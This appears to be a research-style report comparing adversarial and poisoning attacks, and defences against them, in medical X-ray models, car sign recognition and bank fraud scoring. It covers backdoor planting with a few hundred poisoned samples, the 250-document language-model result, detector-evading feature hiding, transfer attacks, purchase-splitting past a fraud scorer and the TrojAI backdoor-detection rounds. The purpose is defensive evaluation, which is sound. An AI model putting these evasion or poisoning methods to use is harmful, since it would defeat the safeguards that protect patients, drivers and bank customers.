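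The hospital can shorten the wait by having radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the model classified as clear. If one in 200 of these X-rays shows a cancer, the radiologists have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and they may still overlook an early tumour. The hospital also has to keep its logs and old model versions until patients' outcomes are known. Otherwise, when the first missed cancers are discovered, it won't be able to tell which other patients to call back.

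## Judging whether a weakness found in one field exists in another

Hospitals have no documented poisoning attacks to learn from, so they have to rely on experiments with traffic signs, everyday photographs or language models. A hospital that assumes every weakness found in those experiments also exists in its own systems will spend money defending against attacks that nobody could carry out, while one that assumes none do may miss a weakness that an attacker could use.

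### What the fields share and where they differ

One reason to expect a weakness found in one field to exist in another is that developers in different fields train networks in the same way and often use the same pretrained networks, public datasets and software. For example, researchers in both medicine and transport have used ResNet-50, a network design made for recognising everyday pictures. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used a pretrained copy to detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used a sign detector built around the same design.

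Abtahi and colleagues point out that even hospitals that develop their own models rely on outside pretrained models, cloud services and software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. A flaw in a shared component can therefore reach these hospitals, along with everyone else who uses it.

Differences between fields can also prevent a weakness in one from existing in another. An attacker can slightly change any of the thousands of pixels in an X-ray, while a payment record has far fewer values, many of them categories. A sticker on a road sign has to work from different distances and in different light, which doesn't matter for a stored X-ray. Fooling a model once may not change the outcome, because a car may combine many camera frames before it shows the driver a sign, and a radiologist may read an X-ray whatever the model reports. Attackers' incentives also differ, since a thief earns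 money from every fraudulent payment that is approved, but few people would profit from a car missing a stop sign.

### Medical images and everyday pictures

Much of the theory about altered inputs, including the 2019 account of useful but fragile "non-robust features", comes from experiments on everyday pictures. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the main experiment behind that account on five collections of medical images:

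1. They trained a network on correctly labelled images.
2. They picked a random target label for each image and altered the image, by at most 4 levels out of 255 per pixel, until the network gave that label.
3. They trained a new network on the altered images, using the target labels as if they were correct.
4. They tested the new network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

In step 4, the new network was 81.6% accurate on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% accurate on a tissue task, where guessing gives 11%. It must have learned from the tiny alterations. To a radiologist, the training set in step 3 would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels, so a network that learned only what people can see should have done no better than chance.

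Mouton and colleagues used no pretrained networks, so a shared starting point can't explain the result. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, but the result is good evidence that the mechanism itself carries over to medicine.

Even when two fields share a weakness, the size of the change an attacker needs can differ. Ma and colleagues attacked a classifier that separates collapsed lungs from healthy chests on X-rays and is 94.0% accurate on unaltered images. When three strong attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1 level out of 255, the classifier got every image wrong. With a limit of 0.3 levels, it got at most 1.6% right. Ma and colleagues cite more than 8 levels as the change typically needed for everyday pictures.

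That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The figure for everyday pictures comes from earlier work on attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label, while Ma and colleagues' attacks could succeed with any wrong label. An image file with 256 grey levels also can't store a change of 0.3 levels, so an attacker editing one has to change a pixel by at least one level.

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why medical models are sensitive. The first is that medical images have rich textures all over, which can draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. The second, which they consider more important, is that networks designed to recognise a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical task, so the loss rises very steeply around each image. The X-ray models became easier to attack when they had to distinguish more findings. Under the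 weakest of the four attacks, with a limit of 0.3 levels, accuracy was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

### Altered medical images are easy to detect until the attacker hides them

In the same experiments, Ma and colleagues trained detectors to recognise altered images from the network's internal responses. They graded the detectors by AUC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. Two of the four types of detector scored above 98% against every attack on all three kinds of medical image. The lowest score from the other two was 65%. Ma and colleagues report that leading detectors for everyday pictures often score below 80% against some of these attacks.

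Ma and colleagues argue that attacks on medical images are easier to detect than attacks on everyday pictures because a network's response to a medical image is usually simple and confined to a small area. An attack shifts that response to places unrelated to the disease, so the altered image stands out. The response to an everyday picture already covers a wide area, so a small distortion is harder to notice.

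Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a mathematical reason why ordinary attacks leave such a clear trace. Suppose a network chooses between answers 0 and 1, and the attacker wants answer 1. Let $z_i$ be one of the features in the network's second-last layer, and let $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ be the weights that connect it to the two answers. The gradient that guides the attack is

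$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1})$$

where $p_1$ is the probability the network currently gives to answer 1. The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is always positive, so the sign never changes. Every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction, until it has a value that clean images rarely produce. The proof applies equally to everyday pictures, but Yao and colleagues found that they could push the features of eye and chest images further.

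They then added a term to the attack that keeps the altered images' features close to those of genuine images with the target label. The altered images evaded a range of leading detectors, and the greater sensitivity of medical features made this easier. Later work therefore supports the finding that medical models are sensitive, but it shows that attacks are easy to detect only if the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

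### Attacks without the hospital's model

In all these tests the attacker had the model file. An outsider would more likely have to use a transfer attack, which is prepared on a substitute model. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested such attacks on photographs of the eye, chest X-rays and slides of lymph-node tissue. They changed each pixel by at most about 2.5 levels out of 255, which was still hard to see.

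The table shows the target model's AUC for telling images with disease from images without. An AUC below 0.5 means the attack has made the model rank images without disease above images with it more often than not. "Pretrained" means that training started from a network already trained to recognise everyday pictures.

| Target and substitute | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
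| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target trained from scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pretraining made the attacks on eye photographs and X-rays much stronger, even between models of different designs, but made those on tissue slides weaker. The effect was largest where pretraining had improved the model most, perhaps because such models keep more of what they learned from everyday pictures and so make similar mistakes.

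The training data also mattered. Bortsova and colleagues trained the substitute on images from other patients in the same collection, with both models of the same design and trained from scratch. This weakened the attack, and the AUC under attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue slides and from 0.48 to 0.56 on X-rays. A hospital with private data therefore has some protection from outsiders, but may lose it by starting from a public pretrained network. In a test with a small private set of eye photographs, the attack cut the AUC of a pretrained model from 0.88 to 0.13. It barely affected a model trained from scratch, although that model's AUC was only 0.61 before the attack.

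Bortsova and colleagues doubt that medical systems are as easy to attack as Ma and colleagues suggest, because attackers without the model file tended to need visible changes to the images before the attack worked well. Their objection applies better to the models trained from scratch than to the pretrained eye models, which failed completely after a subtle change. Knowing whether an attacker could download the network its model started from is more useful to a hospital than a general statement that medical models are fragile.

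### Altered signs and real cars

The first successful test on a commercial sign-recognition system seemed to show that attacks on research models also work on cars. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car past printed speed-limit signs with alterations made to look like wear. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

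However, these altered signs were far from typical. Morgulis and colleagues had displayed about 1,500 designs on a television screen in front of a camera, kept about 100 that fooled a second research model from most angles, and picked the final set by hand. They also counted a sign as successful if it froze the car's system for about a minute. The 40% figure therefore applies to an attacker who screens designs before printing any, and it comes from one car.

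Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from top-selling brands in the United States. One could recognise only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both. The researchers chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera, and prepared each attack against two research models. This gave 30 combinations of attack, research model, car and type of sign, and they drove past each altered sign three times.

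| Published attack | Success against other research models, in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked on every run, and the other 28 always failed. Both successful combinations hid stop signs from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. The published success rates did not predict which attack would work, since the attack with the highest rate never did and the one with the lowest fooled a real car every time.

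Three runs can't rule out an attack that works occasionally, since even one that succeeds half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests also took place in sunshine, at 5 miles per hour, with attacks that the researchers had to rebuild because nobody had published the code. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every model from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

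### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and cleared it from memory only after passing its location. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

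With this kind of memory, hiding a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single detection is enough. Faking a sign has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at moment $j$, and the $m$ moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

The table shows what this means for a strong hiding attack and a weak faking attack.

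| Detection moments | Hiding that works 90% of the time at each moment | Faking that works 10% of the time at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If a car needs a quarter of a second to register a sign, a sign that stays in view for five seconds gives 20 moments. These moments aren't fully independent, since a sticker that fools the camera in one frame will often fool it in the next. This makes hiding a sign somewhat easier than the formula implies, and faking one somewhat harder.

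An attack's average success rate also doesn't show the distance at which it works worst. Wang and colleagues applied RP2 to a research model that the attacker knew completely. The attack hid the stop sign almost every time at 20 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8%, which suggests an effective attack. Allowing for a system's memory of signs it has already detected, however, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%.

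Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The cars' models may differ too much from the research models for the attacks to work, but outsiders can't check because manufacturers keep their models secret.

Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars, so the 6.67% doesn't apply to attacks that fake signs, which memory should make easier. When they tested both versions of SIB on research models that the attacker didn't have, and accounted for memory, hiding worked 12.4% of the time and faking worked 64.2%. A stored map could expose a fake sign, but for 12 of the 13 brands they found to offer sign recognition, they found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera.

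### Why a thief can't edit a payment like a picture

An attacker can set every pixel of an image file separately, but a thief controls only part of a payment record. The thief chooses the shop, the amount and the time, while the bank's software fills in most of the record, including the age of the card, the number of earlier payments that day and the cardholder's usual spending. Some fields also depend on others. In a loan application, for example, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. A loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of \$332.14. If an attack program lowers the amount to \$9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is inconsistent.

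The thief's problem is therefore to choose an action, not a set of numbers:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ G(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f\big(\varphi(h,a)\big) < \tau$$

Here $A$ is the set of things the thief can do, and $G(a)$ is the money that action $a$ brings in. The history $h$ is what the bank already knows about the card. The bank's software, $\varphi$, turns the history and the action into a record. The scorer $f$ approves the payment if the record's score is below $\tau$. In an attack on an image file, the attacker controls the record directly, so $\varphi$ has no effect.

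Suppose a very simple scorer computes

$$s = 0.2r + 0.5n - 0.1g$$

where $r$ is the amount divided by the cardholder's average payment, $n$ is the number of earlier payments that day and $g$ is the card's age in years. The bank refuses payments that score 4 or more. A thief wants to spend \$900 on a five-year-old card whose average payment is \$60 and which has already made four payments that day. The score is 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the bank refuses.

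An attack taken from image research would change every input slightly. Lowering $r$ by 1 and $n$ by 0.5 and raising $g$ by 1 brings the score down to 3.95, which is low enough. But the thief can't remove half a payment or make the card a year older. If only the amount can change, the thief has to spend less than \$750.

The thief can also split the purchase into two payments of \$450. The first scores 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.0. The second scores 3.5, because the day's count has risen to five. The bank approves both, so the thief spends the full \$900. The rules prevent the small, precise change that works on pictures, but not a large change that anyone could think of.

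A published attack success rate for financial data therefore means little unless the researchers enforced such rules, because it may count records that no customer could produce. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that work on tables, uses attacks that must obey rules of this kind, and its data include loan applications. Even a realistic test on loan applications doesn't show whether card-payment models have the same weakness, because an applicant fills in one form, while a thief can attempt many payments and learn from each refusal.

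A bank can run a more relevant test itself. It lists the actions a thief could take, gives a search program a copy of the scorer, and uses its own software to compute the record for every action the program tries. It then reports how much money gets through before it blocks the card.

### From 250 documents to a hospital's X-rays

Souly and colleagues found in experiments on language models that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned records, however large the dataset. Abtahi and colleagues apply this rule to health care in general. They write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, and they use the rule in hypothetical scenarios, including one in which an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned X-rays to a dataset of one million. Their argument rests partly on experiments and partly on analogy.

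An attacker may need fewer than 100 poisoned images to plant a backdoor. In Tamang's test, poisoning 1% of 4,708 small X-rays, or about 47 images, produced a backdoor that worked almost every time.

The claim that the number of poisoned samples needed stays the same as the set of images grows rests mostly on analogy. Abtahi and colleagues state that image networks trained on 10,000 and on 1 million images both need about 200 to 400 poisoned samples. They cite Gu and colleagues, whose main experiment used 8,612 photographs of traffic signs. They also argue that showing a model 250 poisoned samples in three to five passes gives it 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the backdoor. This count doesn't explain why a million clean images couldn't outweigh the poisoned ones.

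**A group of patients can serve as the trigger.** This is the weakest step because Souly and colleagues used a trigger phrase that no clean document contradicted. In the hospital scenario, the model is supposed to miss pneumonia in one group of patients, but the clean data contain correct examples from that group. If the group accounts for 5% of a million X-rays and 10% of its images show pneumonia, 5,000 correct labels contradict the 250 false ones. An artificial mark would avoid this problem, but someone would have to put it on patients' X-rays after the model is in use.

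Abtahi and colleagues grade their confidence in each of their eight scenarios as high, medium or low, and give none of them a high grade. "High" would mean that studies relevant to health care directly support the scenario. "Medium" means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and "low" means that the authors extrapolated with significant uncertainty.

| Scenario | Basis that Abtahi and colleagues give | Confidence |
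|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images in a pneumonia detector | General backdoor studies and an analysis of hospital work | Medium |
| False feedback to a clinical language model | Studies of language models | Medium |
| False feedback to an operating-room scheduler | Studies of programs that learn from rewards | Medium |
| One dishonest hospital in a shared pathology model | Studies of federated learning | Medium |
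| Poisoned base model from a vendor | A study of lasting backdoors, and the SolarWinds attack on a software supplier | Medium |
| Recruits who visit clinics with scripted symptoms | No precedent | Low |
| Altered records of organ allocation | Extrapolation | Low |
| Altered records of triage in a crisis | Speculation | Low |

The grades are more cautious than the paper's summary, which presents the fixed number as an established fact about health care AI. Abtahi and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments only covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, while hospitals increasingly use language models with more than 100 billion.

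A hospital should plan for an insider who plants a few hundred images, but 250 isn't a measured threshold for X-rays. To test whether the size of the dataset matters, a research group could plant the same 250 marked X-rays among 10,000, 100,000 and a million clean ones and compare the attack success rates.

### Four questions to ask about a finding

A reader who comes across an attack from another field can ask the following questions about it.

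1. **Is the mechanism the same?** Find out what causes the weakness and whether the system at hand has that cause. A shared pretrained network is a strong reason to answer yes. If the cause is missing, the finding doesn't apply.
2. **Does the attacker have the same access?** Compare what the researchers could see and change with what a real attacker could. If the real attacker can do less, the published success rate is probably too high, but look for other changes that are open to them.
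3. **Is the system around the model the same?** Check what happens between the model's answer and the final decision, including memory, fixed rules, other sensors and people. If it differs, test the whole system, since the difference may help the attacker.
4. **Is the gain the same?** Consider who would profit, how often the attack has to work and what a failed attempt costs. A low success rate is enough for a thief who can try a thousand times.

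Suppose a bank reads that changing each pixel by one grey level defeats an X-ray classifier. If the bank's fraud scorer is a neural network, the same mechanism may well apply. The access and the surrounding system differ, because a thief can't change the fields that the bank fills in, and the bank can block a card after a few suspicious payments. The attacker also has more to gain, because every approved theft brings in money. The bank can therefore ignore the figure of one grey level, but it should find out how much a thief could steal by splitting purchases.

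## Adapting a defence from one field to another

Once a bank knows which weaknesses its fraud-detection model shares with an X-ray classifier, it can ask whether a hospital's defences would also work on payments. Some would need almost no changes because they don't depend on what the records contain. Others would need so much rework that the bank should treat them as new.

### How much each defence depends on the data

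| Defence | Dependence on the data | Main assumption | What the bank has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures and access control | Hardly any | Attackers can't get the private key | When to sign, and who signs |
| Voting among models trained on separate data | A little | A planted record reaches only one model, and each model has enough data to learn from | How to split the records |
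| Adversarial training and randomised smoothing | Considerable | Harmful changes are small by some known measure | The set of changes to defend against |
| Outlier filters | Heavy | Planted records look unusual by the filter's measure | The measure, the trusted records and the threshold |
| Backdoor detectors | Heavy | The trigger has an expected form, or the suspect model resembles known examples | The search or the example models, and the threshold |

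A hash function treats every file as a string of bytes, so it works equally well on an X-ray and a table of payments. The possible failures involve keys and people, and they differ little between a hospital and a bank.

The proof behind voting also holds for any kind of record, and Reese and colleagues describe certified defences as independent of the field. However, the number of changes the guarantee covers depends on how much each model can learn from its share of the data. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested fraud and credit-risk models on four public datasets. One of these has 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. If a bank split that dataset among 250 models, each would get about 1,140 payments, with only about two frauds among them.

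Payment records also depend on one another. Suppose a planted purchase changes the "usual spending" field in 30 later records. In the proof, this counts as 61 changes, one for the inserted purchase and two for each of the 30 replaced records. The bank can avoid the problem by giving all of a card's payments to the same model, as long as no field draws on other cards.

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that the smoothed model's prediction won't change if the input changes by less than a certain distance, but such a distance means little for payments. Outlier filters and backdoor detectors depend even more on the type of data. A filter needs a measure of how similar records are, and a detector that searches for a patch of pixels doesn't work on payment records.

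### Backdoor detectors on images, text, games and malware

IARPA set up the TrojAI programme partly to find out whether backdoor detectors generalise. Its rounds covered images, text, computer security and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. According to Reese and colleagues, the general approaches carried over, but the teams had to do significant work for each new kind of model. The evaluators couldn't run the image-classification detectors on most other tasks to test their performance.

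The table gives AUCs for two forms of weight analysis. One uses summary statistics for each layer, and the other applies a linear classifier directly to the weights. The teams trained both on example models for each task.

| Round | Summary figures | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 |
| PDF malware detection, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
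| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – |

Weight analysis needs no inputs, which helps to explain why it was so easy to adapt between text and reinforcement learning. The linear classifier's performance fell most within a single task, object detection, from 0.96 in the first round to near chance in the second. Success on other image models is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a hospital's own model.

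Trigger inversion needed more rework because it has to search through possible inputs. On 594 object detectors, ODSCAN, a scanner built for them, had an average accuracy of 0.94, while six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61. In models that answer questions about pictures, a backdoor may need both a mark in the picture and a word in the question. Another team searched for the two together, and looked for the mark in the features that the model extracts from the picture instead of in the pixels. This raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

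These scores don't show which field is hardest to defend. NIST and its partners trained models from scratch when they could, but fine-tuned public models for the object-detection and large-language-model rounds. Fine-tuning makes weight analysis much easier, because a detector can subtract the public model's weights and examine only what changed.

Some rounds were also very small. The best detectors scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024, but the evaluators had only 12 models from that round to analyse. If half of those models were poisoned, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would get a perfect score about one time in five. In the next language-model detection round, in October 2024, the detectors scored below 0.6.

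The choice of measure also matters. On network traffic, the summary-figure method ranked the models fairly well, with a better-than-chance AUC of 0.72, but gave badly wrong probabilities. Its cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 a detector would score by answering "50%" every time. TrojAI used cross-entropy as its main measure in the early rounds before switching to AUC, so teams in those rounds spent much of their effort on getting the probabilities right.

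Detectors' accuracy also varied with how the suspect model was trained. In an August 2024 round on Windows malware, five detectors judged 61% of models correctly when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was below 0.001, and 50% when it was higher. In a reinforcement-learning round that October, the figures were 94% for networks of the default width and 85% for narrow ones. Choosing among well-known network designs made almost no difference in an image round from February 2021. These correlations come from a few hundred models or fewer, so they don't prove that the settings caused the errors, but they are still a good reason for a hospital to train its test models with its supplier's settings.

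### Defences tested on several datasets

Outside TrojAI, few researchers have tested one defence in several fields. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, reports that over 73% were evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and that researchers almost never tested them against attackers who knew the defence. Some papers add a second dataset, but usually one of the same kind. For example, *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) tests a defence for models that write captions on two collections of photographs. On the second, the defence cut the success rates of six attacks from over 95% to between 32% and 61%, but this result doesn't show how well it would work on other kinds of images, such as X-rays.

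Zeng and colleagues ran a more useful test by applying adversarial training, a defence developed mainly on images, to financial records. They compared it with clipping, which pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well a neural network ranked bad records above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores the share of bad records in the data.

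| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

Adversarial training helped on the first three datasets. On loans, it recovered all the lost performance, while the undefended model did worse than guessing would, given that 20% of the loans were bad. It didn't help on the anonymised payments, but results there varied so much between runs that the small differences mean little.

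Clipping never helped. The attack could move each standardised number by only 0.1 standard deviations, so it rarely pushed an ordinary value past the clipping limit. Clipping probably also removed genuine extreme values that would have helped the model recognise fraud.

This defence from image research succeeded with neural networks, but many banks use gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of small sets of yes-or-no questions. These models have no gradient with respect to the input, so the attack that generated the training examples doesn't work on them directly.

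### Moving a detector from X-rays to card payments

Ma and colleagues tested detectors that recognise altered X-rays from the classifier's internal responses. A bank might want to use the same idea to catch payments that thieves have designed to fool its fraud-scoring model.

It has to start by restating which changes an attacker can make. For the X-ray, the rule might be that no pixel changes by more than one grey level. For a payment, the record has to remain valid, and the thief can change only some of the fields. Zeng and colleagues build both conditions into every step of the attack. Leaving out the limit on the size of the change, a step is

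$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + m \odot \Delta_t\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the record so far and $\Delta_t$ is the attack's proposed change. The mask $m$ is 1 for each field the attacker controls and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies field by field. The function $\Pi$ repairs the result, for example by recalculating a loan's monthly instalment or replacing a card type that is part Visa and part Mastercard with a single type.

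An easier method is to run an ordinary attack and throw away the invalid records afterwards. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's answer under each method, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired at every step | Repaired, with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
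| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A lender that used the easy method would have concluded that its loan model was almost immune. The mask left little room for attacks on online payments because that model relied mostly on fields that a thief can't set. Loan applicants, however, control fields that matter, such as the amount and their stated income. Even the last column leaves out large changes such as splitting a purchase, which the bank has to add itself. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their limit doesn't represent what an attack would cost.

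The bank then has to replace the features. If its scorer uses decision trees, there are no layers of neurons for the detector to use. The detector could instead use the path a payment takes through each tree, along with comparisons to the card's history, such as the amount relative to usual spending and the time since the last purchase. It should also examine the whole day's payments together, since each half of a split purchase may look ordinary.

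Reese and colleagues describe a defence for traffic-sign models that compares each input with 300 reference images. If a bank adapts this defence, the reference records have to come from the bank too. When the reference images for the traffic-sign model came from outside its field, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 97% to about 90%.

The hospital's threshold is useless to the bank, because the new features produce scores on a different scale. The bank runs the detector on recent payments that it believes to be genuine, sorts the scores and picks a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. If staff can review 500 false alarms among 10 million payments a day, the highest acceptable rate is

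$$\frac{500}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.005\%$$

A lower false-alarm rate takes more data to measure. At a rate of 1%, 5,000 clean X-rays produce about 50 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. At 0.005%, a bank needs a million genuine payments to get the same 50. The bank should measure the rate again when shopping habits change.

The bank should then test the defence against an informed attacker. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that card-fraud models are vulnerable to transfer attacks, so the bank shouldn't assume that keeping its scorer secret is enough. The test should use a search program to find the actions that earn the attacker the most money without triggering a refused payment from the scorer or an alarm from the detector.

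Suppose simulated thieves steal an average of \$900 per card without the detector. With the detector, they steal \$200 if they don't know about it and \$850 if they do. The detector therefore saves the bank \$700 per card against uninformed thieves but only \$50 against informed ones.

Finally, a bank adapting a hospital's defence works out how much staff time the false alarms will take. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a hospital with 500 scans a day gets 5 false alarms, while a bank with 10 million payments a day gets 100,000. If each takes five minutes to review, the hospital needs 25 minutes a day and the bank needs over 8,300 hours, the daily work of more than 1,000 people.

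A stricter threshold cuts the load but misses more attacks. Suppose thieves make 1,000 altered payments a day:

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught (assumed) | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.005% | 300 | 500 | 38% |

Reese and colleagues suggest combining a fast, less accurate check with a slower, better one. If the bank keeps the 1% threshold and sends the flagged payments to a second automatic check that wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones, staff again see about 500 false alarms. The bank would miss fewer of the 900 attacks than with the strict threshold if the second check catches more than a third of them. The bank gains little if both checks use the same features, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

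### What each field can afford

The table compares the three running cases, assuming that each car reads 200 signs a day and the carmaker has a million cars on the road.

| | Chest X-ray classifier | Traffic-sign recogniser | Card-fraud scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a check | Minutes, except in emergencies | A fraction of a second | A second or so while the shopper waits |
| False alarms a day at 1% | 5 | 2 per car, 2 million in all | 100,000 |
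| Who handles an alarm | A radiologist | The car's software | Mostly software, with staff for a few cases |
| Extra errors a day if accuracy falls by one point | 5 | 2 per car, 2 million in all | 100,000 |
| Trusted data | Expensive, because experts have to label it | Photographs are cheap to collect | Plentiful, but many outcomes arrive weeks later |

A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres a second, so it covers about 3 metres during a check that takes a tenth of a second. A bank has slightly more time for each check but far more checks to run. If it handles ten million payments a day, it must check an average of 116 a second. At that rate, a check as slow as the 14-second smoothing test would need more than 1,600 graphics processors, and more still during busy periods such as Christmas.

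People can review alarms at the hospital, and to some extent at the bank, but not in a moving car, so a carmaker has to test the car's automatic response as part of the defence. Two false alarms a day might be acceptable if the car only ignores the sign and keeps to the stored map's speed limit, but they would be intolerable if it brakes at every alarm.

The threshold also depends on how much harm a missed attack does. A bank can refund a \$900 theft, so it can let some attacks through to avoid refusing thousands of honest customers. A hospital can't undo a late cancer diagnosis, so a sensitive detector is worth 25 minutes of a radiologist's time.

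Lost accuracy is harder to compare. The bank can't judge a defence by overall accuracy, because a scorer that approved every payment in the anonymised dataset would be 99.83% accurate. It should count the legitimate payments refused and the money stolen. The hospital should count missed diseases separately from false alarms.

### What to share and what to test separately

Medicine, transport and finance use many of the same public models and programs, so they gain from sharing signing tools, file scanners and attack programs. A separate version for each field would cost more and get less scrutiny. TrojAI published its datasets and opened its leaderboard to outside teams for a similar reason, although Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped other researchers would be more involved.

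There is also a strong case for sharing incident reports between fields, because so few attacks on training data are known that no single field can learn much from its own. Suppose a hospital finds a backdoor in a public pretrained network. If it publishes the file's hash, a carmaker can check within minutes whether it uses the same file, even if neither knows how the backdoor would affect the recognition of road signs. A useful report would also give the file's source, any known trigger, how the attacker got in and how the hospital noticed, none of which requires patient records. Organisations may still hesitate, because a report can damage their reputation or help other attackers before everyone has replaced the file.

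Shared test results are much less useful. The loan model looked almost immune to attack or highly vulnerable depending on how the attack handled invalid records, and a weight-analysis method that did well on one set of object detectors performed close to chance on another. A certificate that a detector "works" would not show such differences. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before critical use. Such a body could maintain common attack programs, but it would have to run them on each field's models and records, assuming that field's attackers and using its alarm limits.

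The bank can therefore use the hospital's signing software unchanged and reuse the voting code after changing how it splits the records. The bank should treat the altered-input detector as an idea to try, and budget for building and testing a new one.

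## Meeting the rules for medical, transport and financial systems

The hospital, the carmaker and the bank can use the same signing software, but they answer to different regulators. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, explicitly mentions attacks on models. Of the three running cases, only the X-ray classifier will have to meet those provisions as they stand. The carmaker and the bank mainly follow vehicle security and banking rules written more for servers and networks than for training data.

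### What Article 15 requires

The Act places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The developer must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

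- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pretrained components
- altered inputs
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and no number of planted records that a model must withstand. It requires measures against attacks only "where appropriate", so the developer has to argue which attacks matter, and much of that argument depends on the threat model. A developer that does nothing about poisoning should be able to show why nobody could plant records in its data.

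The phrase "unauthorised third parties" doesn't describe insiders well. An employee whose job is to write X-ray reports, and who enters 50 false ones, is neither a third party nor unauthorised to write reports. But the list of attacks doesn't repeat that limit, so a cautious developer would plan for insiders too.

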